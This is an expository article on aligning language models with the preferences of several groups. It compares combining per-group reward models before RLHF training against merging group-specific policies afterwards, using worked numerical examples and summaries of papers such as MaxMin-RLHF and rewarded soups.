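# Combining group reward models before training or merging group-specific policies afterwards

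## Group rewards, regularized training and the two orders of combining

Developers adapt most language models to human preferences through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and the developer fits a reward model, which gives each response a score, to their choices. The developer then trains the language model further to favor responses with high scores. Developers usually use one reward model for everybody. When groups want different things, for example when some users like long, warm answers and others want two dry sentences, someone has to decide how much each group counts.

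The developer can make that decision before or after training. In combined-reward training, the developer fits a reward model for each group, combines these models into one objective and trains a single policy on it. A policy is a model seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The alternative is to train a separate policy for each group and merge the policies afterwards, either by averaging their network parameters or by combining their next-token probabilities while they generate text. The two orders sometimes lead to the same policy, but often do not.

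Much of the evidence on how the two orders compare comes from experiments where objectives such as helpfulness, harmlessness and humor stand in for groups. *Projection Optimization* (Xiong and Singh, 2025) treats the setting with one reward per group as a special case of the setting with many objectives, which is mathematically correct. It is less clear whether the experimental results carry over to groups of people, whose ratings of the same response vary, unlike a humor classifier's.

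### Learning a reward from comparisons

The standard link between choices and scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that each response y to a prompt x has a hidden reward r(x,y), and that people choose y over another response y′ with probability

P(y preferred to y′) = exp(r(x,y)) / [exp(r(x,y)) + exp(r(x,y′))] = σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y′)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a coin flip. A gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 3 about 95%.

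*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) describes the usual way to fit a reward model. The model is often a copy of the language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. Training minimizes the average of −log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)), where y_w is the response the annotator chose and y_l is the one they rejected. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences.

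The same procedure produces a group reward model when the developer uses only one group's comparisons. This requires knowing which group each comparison came from. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the data include these labels. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) infers them with an algorithm that assigns each annotator to the reward model that best explains that person's choices, refits each reward model on its own annotators, and repeats. In a test with 60 annotators simulated by GPT-4 and drawn from two groups, the algorithm had placed every annotator in the right cluster after the fourth round.

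Pooling everyone's comparisons without group labels can hide disagreements between groups. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, half the population ranks three alternatives A, B, C in that order, with rewards 1, 1/2 and 0, and the other half ranks them in reverse. Every comparison in the pooled data comes out at 50%, so a single reward model cannot distinguish the compromise B from either extreme. With unequal groups, pooling favors the larger one. Chakraborty and colleagues trained single reward models on mixtures of two simulated user groups and measured their accuracy at predicting each group's choices. With equal shares, accuracy was 67% for one group and 70% for the other. At ten to one, it was 72% for the majority and 42% for the minority, which is worse than guessing. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human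 Feedback*, object that pooling already aggregates people's preferences, but in a way nobody chose or can easily inspect.

### The missing zero point

The Bradley-Terry formula depends only on the difference between two rewards, so adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves every predicted choice unchanged. Comparisons therefore cannot determine the zero point, however many are collected. *ResponseRank* (2025) restates the classical result that comparisons identify rewards up to one additive constant, provided that chains of wins link every item to every other. In RLHF, people compare responses to the same prompt and almost never responses to different prompts, so in principle each prompt has its own free constant.

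The same holds between groups. Group A's choices constrain only A's reward model, and nothing ties A's constant to B's, so a reward of 2 for A can't be compared with a reward of 2 for B.

Developers use different conventions to set the constant added to a reward. Rafailov and colleagues report that earlier work shifted rewards so that their average over the data was zero. Xiong and Singh require every reward to have the same expected value under a known base policy. Zhong and colleagues add a constant large enough to make all rewards positive. The choice is harmless for a single reward, but it can change which policy is best under some ways of combining groups.

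The scale is also a convention. A fuller version of the model divides the reward gap by a temperature, which measures how noisy people's choices are. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) shows that multiplying reward weights and temperature by the same constant leaves every choice probability unchanged. The formula above sets the temperature to 1, so a group whose members choose very consistently ends up with larger reward gaps than a group with noisier members, even if the first group cares no more about the outcome.

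### Training a policy on one reward

Training on a reward alone tends to go wrong, because the policy can drift to responses unlike anything the annotators compared, where the reward model's scores mean little. Developers therefore penalize distance from a reference policy π_ref, usually the model as it stood before this stage of training. The objective is to maximize

E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

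where the expectation runs over prompts x and over responses y that the policy π produces, and β > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average under π of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they part.

This problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues derive in a few lines. Fix a prompt and define

Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β),

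π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

Dividing by Z(x) makes the probabilities in π_r sum to one. Substituting these definitions into the objective turns it into

β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_r).

The first term does not depend on π at all. The second is never positive, and it equals zero only when π is identical to π_r. So the best policy is π_r, or in short

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β).

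The result predates its use in language models. *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence* (2025) traces it to Peters and Schaal (2007) and Go and colleagues (2023).

Training multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, then rescales the results to sum to one. A small β puts nearly all the probability on the highest-reward response, and a large β keeps the policy close to the reference. Only the ratio r/β matters, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt multiplies the numerator and Z(x) by the same factor, which cancels, so the reward's missing zero point doesn't affect the trained policy.

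Solving the formula for the reward gives r(x,y) = β · log(π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β · log Z(x), so the optimal policy determines the reward up to a constant for each prompt. Rafailov and colleagues used this to build direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy directly from comparisons without a separate reward model.

In practice nobody computes π_r directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. Reinforcement learning and DPO approximate π_r, and how close they come depends on the data, the network and the training run.

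### A running example

In a small example, one prompt has only three possible responses, y1, y2 and y3, the reference policy is uniform, and β = 1. Group A's rewards are (3, 0, 2) and group B's are (0, 2, 1), where each group's least favorite response has reward 0 by convention. A likes y1 best, B likes y2 best, and y3 is second choice for both. Under the Bradley-Terry model, members of A choose y1 over y3 about 73% of the time, and members of B choose y2 over y3 just as often.

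For group A the exponentials are e³ ≈ 20.09, e⁰ = 1 and e² ≈ 7.39, which sum to 28.47. For group B they are 1, 7.39 and 2.72, which sum to 11.11. The uniform reference multiplies every exponential by one third, which cancels, so each group's policy is its exponentials divided by their sum. The table rounds the probabilities so that each row sums to one.

| | y1 | y2 | y3 | Average reward for A | Average reward for B |
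|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for group A | 3 | 0 | 2 | | |
| Reward for group B | 0 | 2 | 1 | | |
| Reference policy | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1.67 | 1.00 |
| Group A's policy | 0.705 | 0.035 | 0.260 | 2.64 | 0.33 |
| Group B's policy | 0.090 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.76 | 1.58 |

Each group does well under its own policy, but worse under the other group's policy than under the untrained reference. Both group policies give the compromise response y3 less probability than the reference does, because each shifts probability toward its own group's favorite response.

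### The two orders, step by step

Combined-reward training goes as follows.

1. Collect comparisons from each group and fit one reward model per group.
2. Choose a welfare function, a rule that turns the groups' rewards into one number, and choose the group weights, non-negative numbers summing to one that set how much each group counts.
3. Train one policy on the resulting objective, with the KL penalty toward π_ref.
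4. To change the welfare function or the weights, return to step 2 and train again.

Merging puts the decision about weights after the training.

1. Collect comparisons from each group and fit one reward model per group, or plan to use DPO and skip the reward models.
2. Train one group policy per group, each from the same π_ref and with the same β.
3. Choose the group weights.
4. Merge the group policies, either by a weighted average of their parameters, as in rewarded soups, or by mixing their next-token probabilities, as in the multi-objective decoding of Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*.
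5. To change the weights, return to step 3. No further training is necessary.

The second list has no step for choosing a welfare function. In their basic form both merging methods take group weights and nothing else.

### Welfare functions and where to apply them

Write u_A and u_B for the two groups' rewards and w_A and w_B for their weights. Three welfare functions come up again and again in this literature:

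- The weighted average, w_A·u_A + w_B·u_B, is the utilitarian rule. A gain for one group can make up for a loss to the other.
- The minimum, min(u_A, u_B), is the egalitarian rule. Only the worse-off group counts, and the weights drop out.
- The power mean, (w_A·u_A^p + w_B·u_B^p)^(1/p), has a parameter p that sets how much inequality costs. At p = 0 the formula breaks down, and its limit, the weighted geometric mean u_A^(w_A) · u_B^(w_B), takes its place.

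The power mean includes the other two, since p = 1 gives the weighted average and p → −∞ gives the minimum. Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, define it for positive rewards only and note that it never decreases as p increases. They also cite a result by Cousins that the weighted power means are the only welfare functions that satisfy a short list of axioms.

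With equal weights in the running example, y1, with rewards (3, 0), and y3, with rewards (2, 1), both have a weighted average of 1.5. For any p below 1, y3 scores higher. Its geometric mean is about 1.41 and its minimum is 1, while y1 scores 0 on both.

Because a policy produces many responses, the welfare function W can be applied either before or after averaging over them. Per-output welfare, E[W(r_A, r_B)], applies W to the groups' rewards for each response and then averages the results. Expected-reward welfare, W(E[r_A], E[r_B]), averages each group's reward over the policy's responses and then applies W to the averages. The two are always equal when W is a weighted average, because the expectation of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the expectations. For other welfare functions, they can rank policies in opposite orders.

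This example uses the minimum and leaves out the KL penalty for now. One policy always answers y3. Another answers y3 two thirds of the time and y2 one third of the time.

| | Average rewards (A, B) | Per-output minimum | Expected-reward minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always y3 | (2, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| y3 two thirds, y2 one third | (4/3, 4/3) | 2/3 | 4/3 |

Per-output welfare is higher for the steady policy because every y2 response gives group A no reward. Expected-reward welfare is higher for the mixture because group B's gain from y2 raises the lower of the two groups' average rewards over many responses.

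Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning have long distinguished the two versions, calling the per-output one expected scalarized returns and the one on averages scalarized expected returns. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) recommends the version on averages when the same user relies on a policy many times and the returns add up, and the per-output version when each episode serves a different user. In *It's a matter of timescale*, Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026) contrast a company that processes thousands of videos a day with a patient who undergoes a treatment once. A group of users looks more like the company, since it uses the policy thousands of times, but a member who asks one important question and gets a zero looks more like the patient. Neither version is right in every case, and choosing the minimum does not determine which of the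 two policies in the table is better, because that also depends on whether the minimum is applied per output or to averages.

The papers on groups split the same way. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, combine the groups' rewards response by response. Zhong and colleagues apply the welfare function to each group's expected reward, averaged over prompts as well as responses, so a policy may favor A on some prompts and compensate B on others. Chakraborty and colleagues maximize the minimum of the groups' expected rewards, less the KL penalty. Xiong and Singh start from a power mean for each response but optimize a power mean of expected rewards, subtracting the penalty from each group's reward before combining them. Subtracting the penalty before or after combining gives the same result for the minimum, because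 the penalty is the same for every group, but not for a power mean between the minimum and the weighted average.

Per-output welfare is the simpler of the two to train on because W(r_A, r_B) scores each response and can replace r in the closed-form solution. Expected-reward welfare offers no such fixed score unless W is a weighted average. Otherwise, the value of an extra unit of A's reward depends on how well A already does under the whole policy, which changes during training. The algorithm of Chakraborty and colleagues therefore checks at every step which group is worst off and updates the policy on that group's reward.

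## The case for combining rewards first

Supporters of combined-reward training argue that a written formula avoids the hidden aggregation that comes with pooling. Zhong and colleagues separate the statistical problem of learning what each group wants from the normative problem of weighing the groups against each other, so a developer can defend or change the weighing without relearning anyone's preferences. Supporters also argue that the method is practical because it produces one model, which is what companies already train and deploy. Park and colleagues argue that fine-tuning a model for every person may be impractical, and they imagine regulators who require a single model for everyone.

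The simplest version averages the groups' rewards and trains on the result. In the running example, equal weights give y1, y2 and y3 scores of 1.5, 1 and 1.5. Their exponentials are 4.48, 2.72 and 4.48, which sum to 11.68, so the trained policy chooses the three responses with probabilities of about 0.384, 0.233 and 0.384. Under this policy, group A's average reward is 1.92 and group B's is 0.85.

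Under the untrained reference policy, these averages were 1.67 and 1.00. Equal weights therefore leave B worse off than no training, because A's rewards span three points and B's only two, which gives A more influence on the average. A developer who dislikes this outcome can change the formula.

### One formula from minimum to maximum

Park and colleagues offer a whole family of formulas. For rewards r_1, …, r_N from N people or groups, the combined reward is

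Agg_α = (1/α) · log[(1/N) · Σ_i exp(α·r_i)],

and for α = 0 it is the plain average. As α falls toward −∞ the result approaches the smallest reward, and as α rises toward +∞ it approaches the largest. This is per-output welfare, so the developer can train one policy directly on the combined scores. Unlike the power mean, the formula also works for negative rewards.

The table applies it to the running example, with β = 1 as before.

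| α | Scores of y1, y2, y3 | Trained policy | Average reward for A | Average reward for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −∞ (minimum) | 0, 0, 1 | 0.212, 0.212, 0.576 | 1.79 | 1.00 |
| −1 | 0.64, 0.57, 1.38 | 0.249, 0.231, 0.520 | 1.79 | 0.98 |
| 0 (average) | 1.50, 1.00, 1.50 | 0.384, 0.233, 0.384 | 1.92 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 2.36, 1.43, 1.62 | 0.533, 0.212, 0.255 | 2.11 | 0.68 |
| +∞ (maximum) | 3, 2, 2 | 0.576, 0.212, 0.212 | 2.15 | 0.64 |

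Lowering α moves probability from y1, which A loves and B dislikes, to the compromise y3. With the minimum, B is back at its reference level of 1.00 and A still gains.

Park and colleagues justify the family with six axioms from social choice theory, the study of how to turn individual preferences into collective decisions:

- Monotonicity: raising one group's reward and leaving the others alone is an improvement.
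- Symmetry: swapping the groups' names changes nothing.
- Continuity: a tiny change in rewards cannot cause a sudden jump in the collective ranking.
- Independence of unconcerned agents: a group that gets the same reward from two responses has no influence on which of them ranks higher.
- Translation independence: adding a constant to the rewards leaves the ranking as it was.
- The Pigou-Dalton principle: moving reward from a better-off group to a worse-off one, with the total unchanged, is an improvement.

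They state that their formula, up to any increasing transformation, is the only one that satisfies all six axioms. But it violates the Pigou-Dalton principle when α is positive and satisfies only a weak form of it when α is zero. Responses y1, with rewards (3, 0), and y3, with rewards (2, 1), have the same total, so the principle requires y3 to rank higher. With α = 1 it ranks lower, and with α = 0, the plain average, the two tie. A developer who accepts all six axioms therefore has to choose a negative α, but the axioms don't determine which one.

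Rewards that are equal "up to any increasing transformation" can also produce different policies. Park and colleagues give a second formula, the average of (exp(α·r_i) − 1)/α, and treat it as interchangeable with the first because both rank responses in the same order. The two are interchangeable for a policy that always picks the top response, but under KL regularization the sizes of the gaps between rewards matter too. With α = −1, the second formula gives y3 a probability of 0.40 instead of 0.52.

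In their own small experiment with the family, they trained models to summarize Reddit posts, combining separate rewards for accuracy, coverage and coherence with α set to −∞, −1, 0, 1 and ∞. They published sample summaries for each setting but no scores. The three rewards also represent qualities of a summary rather than groups of readers.

### What the formula needs to know about zero and scale

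Translation independence guarantees that the ranking stays the same when the same constant is added to every group's rewards. It doesn't solve the problem of the missing zero point, because comparisons determine each group's rewards only up to a separate constant.

Suppose the developer adds 1 to all of B's rewards in the running example. This changes none of B's predicted choices, but the minimum scores for y1, y2 and y3 become 1, 0 and 2, and the trained policy becomes about (0.245, 0.090, 0.665). The probability of B's favorite response falls from 21% to 9% because B now looks better off. In the original units, B's average reward drops from 1.00 to 0.85.

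Zhong and colleagues face the same difficulty after replacing translation independence with scale independence, which means that multiplying all rewards by the same positive number leaves the ranking unchanged. This assumption leads to the power mean family, from which they study the utilitarian average, the egalitarian minimum, and Nash welfare, which is the geometric mean. They point out that the utilitarian rule is the only one in the family whose ranking stays the same when each group's rewards are shifted by a different amount. Nash welfare is the only one whose ranking stays the same when each group's rewards are rescaled by a different factor, so no rule in the family has both properties. The average therefore needs reward scales that are comparable across groups, Nash welfare needs a meaningful zero point for each group's rewards, and the minimum needs both.

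They acknowledge that the constant they add to keep rewards positive can change which policy comes out best. They describe the Nash bargaining version, which multiplies together the groups' gains over their baselines and admits only policies where every group gains. If each baseline is shifted and rescaled along with its group's rewards, the best policy stays the same. Someone still has to choose the baselines. If they are set to each group's reward under the reference policy, the equal-weight policy above is ruled out because B does worse than its baseline.

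This is probably the most serious weakness in the argument from explicitness. Anyone can read the formula, but the conventions used to produce its inputs also determine part of the social choice.

### Learning several reward models from limited data

Splitting the comparisons by group leaves less data for each reward model. According to both theory papers, however, the groups' models can share most of what they learn.

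Park and colleagues assume that a common set of k features describes every response, and that each person's reward is a weighted sum of these features with personal weights. All N people help to learn the features, and each person's N_p comparisons determine only that person's k weights. Leaving out constants, the shortfall of the resulting policy, measured in combined reward, is at most about

√[k·log C/(N·N_p) + (k + log N)/N_p],

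where C measures how rich the class of possible features is. The term for the shared features shrinks with the total number of comparisons. The term for the personal weights shrinks only with each person's own. Park and colleagues also prove that no method can do better than order √(k/N_p) in the worst case, so with many people their bound is close to the best possible.

As written, the proof of the upper bound works only for α = 0. For other values, it assumes that a constant is finite, but the ratio defining that constant is not. The gap between rewards 0 and 1 equals the gap between 1 and 2, but the corresponding gaps in exp(α·r) differ, so the ratio divides a positive number by zero. The developer learns about reward gaps from comparisons, but the exponential formula depends on reward levels, so a repaired proof would have to use whatever determines those levels.

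Zhong and colleagues, who work with expected-reward welfare, proceed in two stages:

1. Fit all parties' reward models together, with a shared structure of r dimensions inside a known feature space of d dimensions, and work out for each party the range of reward models that the data leave plausible.
2. Score every candidate policy by the lowest welfare it could have under any plausible reward models, and choose the policy with the highest score.

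The pessimism in the second stage prevents a policy from being chosen merely because there is little data about it. With M parties and n comparisons from each, the welfare shortfall is at most of order √[(r² + d·r²·log d/M + log M)/n], times a factor that depends on how well the data cover the best policy. The large term, which contains d, shrinks as the number of parties grows. The bound is the same for all three welfare functions, so in this setting a fairer objective does not require more data.

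The Nash version was tested in a simulation with 24 parties in three clusters, three prompts and nine possible responses. Half of the parties supplied twice as many comparisons as the others. The Nash version came closer to the best achievable Nash welfare than separate reward models without the shared structure did. Two pooled reward models stayed well short of that level however much data they received. One of them gave every party equal total weight, but this didn't help because a single reward model could not represent three clusters that disagreed. The simulation did not involve a language model. The theory assumes linear rewards and policies that always give the same response to a prompt, and its main results leave out the KL penalty.

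Combining first can work without rewards. People sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no reward model can represent. For such cases, Zhong and colleagues average the parties' preference margins for each pair of responses. They then look for a von Neumann winner, a randomized policy that no other policy beats in these averaged comparisons.

### MaxMin-RLHF

Chakraborty and colleagues carried the minimum rule through to trained language models. Their algorithm, MaxMin-RLHF, runs as follows.

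1. Fix the number of groups, then sort the annotators and fit one reward model per group with the clustering algorithm described earlier, a form of expectation-maximization.
2. Let the current policy answer a set of prompts, and compute each group's average reward.
3. Find the group with the lowest average.
4. Update the policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on that group's reward minus the KL penalty.
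5. Return to step 2.

In the running example, B gets 1.00 under the reference policy and A gets 1.67, so B starts as the worst-off group and the early updates follow B's reward. Under B's own policy, A would get only 0.76, so A becomes the worst-off group before training reaches that policy, and the updates switch to A's reward. In its dual form, the same problem is a search for group weights. The zero point matters here too. If the developer adds 1 to B's rewards, B starts at 2.00 and the first update follows A's reward.

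The case for the algorithm begins with what Chakraborty and colleagues call an impossibility result, which concerns one reward model fitted to everybody's comparisons. They show that such a model learns the average of the groups' choice probabilities, weighted by each group's share of the data. They then define a group's alignment gap as the difference between two values of the regularized objective under that group's true reward: the value for the group's own best policy, and the value for the policy trained on the pooled model. The gap is at least a constant times

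ε · (1 − η)/β²,

where η is the group's share of the data and ε measures how far its preferences stand apart from those of the other groups. Small groups with unusual tastes lose the most.

"Impossibility" is a strong word for the fact that any single policy, including the one MaxMin-RLHF produces, falls short of some group's best policy when the groups' best policies differ. Training on the minimum group reward changes which groups lose and how much the worst-off group loses.

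The smaller MaxMin experiment used GPT-2, an early language model, to write movie reviews. A simulated majority of 80% preferred positive reviews, as judged by a sentiment classifier, and a simulated minority of 20% preferred short ones. The model trained on pooled data wrote positive reviews but ignored length, while the MaxMin model wrote reviews that were both positive and short. Because each group had a single preference, the experiment in effect combined two objectives.

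The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and three pairs of user groups whose preferences GPT-4 simulated. Chakraborty and colleagues varied the ratio of the groups in the pooled data. GPT-4 then judged each trained model against the original Tulu2-7B on 50 prompts. The table shows the pooled reward model's accuracy on one pair of groups and the win rates averaged over all three pairs.

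| Training | Accuracy, majority | Accuracy, minority | Win rate, majority | Win rate, minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 55.2% | 52.9% |
| Pooled, 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 56.3% | 48.2% |
| Pooled, 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 55.0% | 48.0% |
| Pooled, 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 55.0% | 45.4% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | | | 56.6% | 57.2% |

Most of the drop in minority accuracy has already happened at a 2:1 ratio. The win rates follow the same pattern. MaxMin-RLHF serves the minority much better than the imbalanced pooled models, with no visible loss for the majority.

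However, Chakraborty and colleagues trained the group reward models on an even split of users, so the 1:1 row is the closest comparison. MaxMin-RLHF beats that row for all six groups, which is encouraging, but its lead is 8 points for one group and less than 3 for the other five. With 50 prompts, differences of 2 or 3 points could easily be chance.

### Pooling is not the same as combining

The accuracy in the table falls because of pooling, not because of averaging or training one policy for everyone. A developer who fits a separate reward model for each group and then averages the models gets a different result.

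If both groups in the running example contribute equal numbers of comparisons, then in the pooled data y1 beats y3 half of the time, y1 beats y2 54% of the time and y3 beats y2 57% of the time. A reward model fitted to these data gives the three responses nearly equal scores, and the trained policy is about (0.348, 0.286, 0.366), close to the uniform reference. Averaging the separate reward models instead gives the policy (0.384, 0.233, 0.384). Pooling averages choice probabilities, which move toward 50% when groups disagree, while combining reward models averages the rewards.

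The difference grows when one group supplies more data than the other. If A supplies ten times as many comparisons as B, y1 beats y3 in 69% of the pooled data, and the pooled model moves toward A. The average of the separate models does not change, as long as B still supplies enough data to fit its own model. Averaging therefore lets developers choose the group weights independently of how much data each group supplies.

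Chakraborty and colleagues did not train a policy on the plain average of their separate group reward models. Their results therefore support learning a separate reward model for each group, but can't show how much of the gain comes from the minimum rule. Measuring that requires an experiment that holds the group reward models fixed and varies only the formula for combining them.

### Comparing formulas in federated training

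Two later papers do this for groups taken from opinion surveys. Both use federated training, where each group's data stay with the group. A central server generates responses with the current policy and sends them to the groups, which score them locally and return only the scores. The server then combines the scores into one reward for a PPO update. The rest of the training pipeline is unchanged, which is another practical argument for combining rewards.

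*A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) compared four ways of combining group rewards on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model. These were the average, the minimum, the maximum and an adaptive rule. The groups were countries in the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys, and the model had to predict how people would divide between the answers to 2,554 multiple-choice questions. A country's reward measured how close the prediction came to that country's distribution, as estimated by a small preference model.

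The choice of formula often made little difference. With a reward based on cosine similarity, all four had the same average distance from the countries' distributions, 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the same distance for the worst-served country, 0.06. When the reward was the distance itself, the maximum rule had the lowest average distance, 0.03, but the highest for the worst-served country, 0.07 against 0.06. In a task where the model ranked the answers, the adaptive rule had the best average score on one measure, 0.61 against 0.58 for plain averaging, but plain averaging did slightly better for the worst-served country, 0.47 against 0.45.

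The same researchers developed the adaptive rule further. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, describe it as a middle way between the average, which can neglect the worst-served groups, and the minimum, which ignores everyone else at each step. The server keeps a running average h_g of each group's past rewards and sets the group's weight α_g in proportion to exp((1 − h_g)/0.1). With two groups at 0.7 and 0.8, the lagging group gets a weight of 0.73 and the other 0.27. The combined reward for a response is

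log[(1/N) · Σ_g exp(α_g·r_g)].

When the groups' rewards are already almost equal, the server returns to the plain average.

The formula resembles that of Park and colleagues but behaves differently. The weights and rewards all lie between 0 and 1, so the exponentials are nearly linear and the result is close to a weighted average whose weights change during training. The protection for lagging groups comes from the changing weights, since the exponential itself slightly favors groups that are doing well.

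APPA did best overall in tests on three models with 0.6 to 3 billion parameters. The groups were countries in one dataset and US demographic groups in the other. APPA improved the worst group's score by up to 28% over plain averaging. On the country data, it had both the highest average and the highest worst-group score for all three models. But when the smallest model predicted the answers of US demographic groups, the minimum rule had a higher average score than APPA, 0.823 against 0.780. This is odd because the minimum rule is supposed to sacrifice the average, and the researchers attribute it to the model's small size.

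These groups correspond to real populations, so the evidence is more relevant than tests with helpfulness and harmlessness. But the setting is unusually favorable to combining rewards. Every group's reward is a similarity score between 0 and 1, which mostly avoids the problem of zero points and scales that comes with learned rewards. Predicting survey answers is also very different from writing a reply that people in different countries would like.

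### Reshaping rewards before adding them

A developer can also apply a nonlinear function to each reward before adding them together. Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, borrow the idea from economics, where an extra loaf of bread is worth more to a hungry person than to a full one. They object that in a plain sum, several decent scores can offset a terrible one, and that a plain sum rewards further gains on a dimension already good enough.

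Their transformation has a threshold τ. Below it, the reward becomes β′·(r − τ), where β′ is a penalty factor unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty. Above it, the reward follows a curve that flattens at a rate set by a parameter γ. With γ = 1, the curve is log(r − τ + 1). Applied to both groups in the running example with γ = 1 and τ = 0, the transformation gives y1 a total of 1.39 and y3 a total of 1.79, whereas the plain sum gives both 3. The curve has the same effect as a negative α, but it needs a meaningful threshold for every group, so choosing τ again means choosing a zero point.

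Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested the method on two objectives rather than on different groups. They trained Gemma 2B on the sum of a helpfulness reward and a harmlessness reward, transforming only the latter, with γ = 1, τ = 0 and a penalty factor of 2, chosen by a search on validation data. A larger model compared the results with those of a model trained on the plain sum. Excluding ties, it preferred the transformed version 75% of the time on harmlessness and 52% on helpfulness. Without the extra penalty, helpfulness fell sharply because the model began to dodge questions. The plain sum weighted the two rewards equally, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the curve from that of giving harmlessness more weight.

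### Gaming the formula

When the aggregation formula is explicit, annotators can also work out how to misreport their preferences to get the result they want. Park and colleagues illustrate this with annotators who report probabilities instead of picking a winner, a format they prove equivalent to reward aggregation under the standard choice model. All annotators but one put 20% on the first answer and 80% on the second. The last one honestly puts 60% on the first. If the developer takes the minimum report for each answer and rescales, the first answer gets one third. If the last annotator claims 87% instead, the first answer gets about 60%, which matches that annotator's true preference.

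Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that annotators could also answer strategically under their own procedure, and their guarantees assume honest answers. Park and colleagues propose charging annotators for the loss their reports cause to others, which makes honesty the best strategy. They suggest that a government could collect the charge as a tax, or a company could build it into annotators' payments, but they concede that most existing RLHF systems have no similar mechanism.

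## The case for averaging the weights of group policies

A developer who uses the formulas in the previous section has to choose one before training starts. *Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) argues against fixing the trade-off in advance, because a single model can't match everyone's preferences and because the decision then moves from the people it affects to the engineers, who often document it poorly. The paper borrows Kirk and colleagues' phrase "tyranny of the crowdworker" for models that reflect the expectations of a few annotators, mostly in the United States. It proposes training one specialist per reward, testing different blends of them, and then choosing a blend.

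If no single model suits everyone, a developer can give different users different blends. That doesn't help a developer who has to ship one model to everybody, as Park and colleagues imagine. But even that developer benefits from choosing the blend after training, because it is hard to predict what a 60/40 split between two groups will produce, and because preferences change. Rame and colleagues favor limits on personalization because it could reinforce people's biases and polarize public debate.

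### The recipe

A network's parameters are also called its weights, so "weight averaging" here means averaging parameters. The group weights are a separate set of numbers.

1. Take one starting model that already follows instructions.
2. From that same start, run reinforcement learning once per reward. With N rewards, this gives N sets of parameters, θ_1, …, θ_N.
3. Choose interpolation weights λ_1, …, λ_N, which are non-negative and sum to one, and compute θ_λ = λ_1·θ_1 + … + λ_N·θ_N.
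4. Repeat step 3 for many settings of λ, and keep the one that scores best on the user's own reward over a set of validation prompts.
5. Run the network with parameters θ_λ like any other model.

In step 3, if a parameter is 0.20 in one specialist and 0.30 in the other, equal interpolation weights give 0.25. The merged network is the same size as each specialist, so running it takes no more compute. The name "rewarded soups" comes from *Model soups* (2022), which averaged several models fine-tuned for the same task and often produced a better model. Rewarded soups averages models trained on different rewards and uses λ to set the balance between them.

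Rame and colleagues treat combined-reward training as the standard that rewarded soups should match. With two rewards and group weights in steps of 0.1, combined-reward training takes eleven training runs, while rewarded soups takes two.

### Why averaging two networks can work

The average of two good networks is not necessarily good. Two networks can compute the same function with their neurons in a different order, and averaging them then mixes neurons that do unrelated jobs. Averaging works when the networks have linear mode connectivity. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019) defines this property using an error barrier, which is the highest error anywhere on the straight line between the two networks' weights, minus the mean error of the two networks. They are linearly connected if the barrier is close to zero, which in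 practice the paper takes to mean below two percentage points.

They trained pairs of image classifiers that started from the same parameters but saw the data in different orders. When those parameters were random, error along the line between the two trained networks' parameters rose to the level of random guessing for all but the smallest network. This rise disappeared when the pair first shared enough training, about 3% of the total for a small network and 20% for a larger one.

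In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) fine-tuned pairs of image models from one pre-trained network and found no barrier between them. They found clear barriers between models trained from scratch, even when both started from the same random parameters. This is why the recipe requires a shared starting model.

Text models fine-tuned from the same starting point do not always average well. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned many copies of BERT, an early language model, on tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the random seed, which set the order of the data and the initial values of the final layer. Even so, some pairs had large barriers between them, and the copies fell into clusters. On the sentence task, one cluster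 relied on shared words and another on syntax. Policies trained for different groups may also learn different strategies, which could make them harder to average.

More recent evidence on language models is mostly reassuring. In *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, an open 4-billion-parameter model, on math problems with six methods. They used low-rank adapters (LoRA), small add-on matrices that are trained while the original parameters stay fixed. Two runs of the same method with different seeds moved the parameters in very different directions, yet the average of the two performed as well as either run. Most pairs of methods also showed no barrier.

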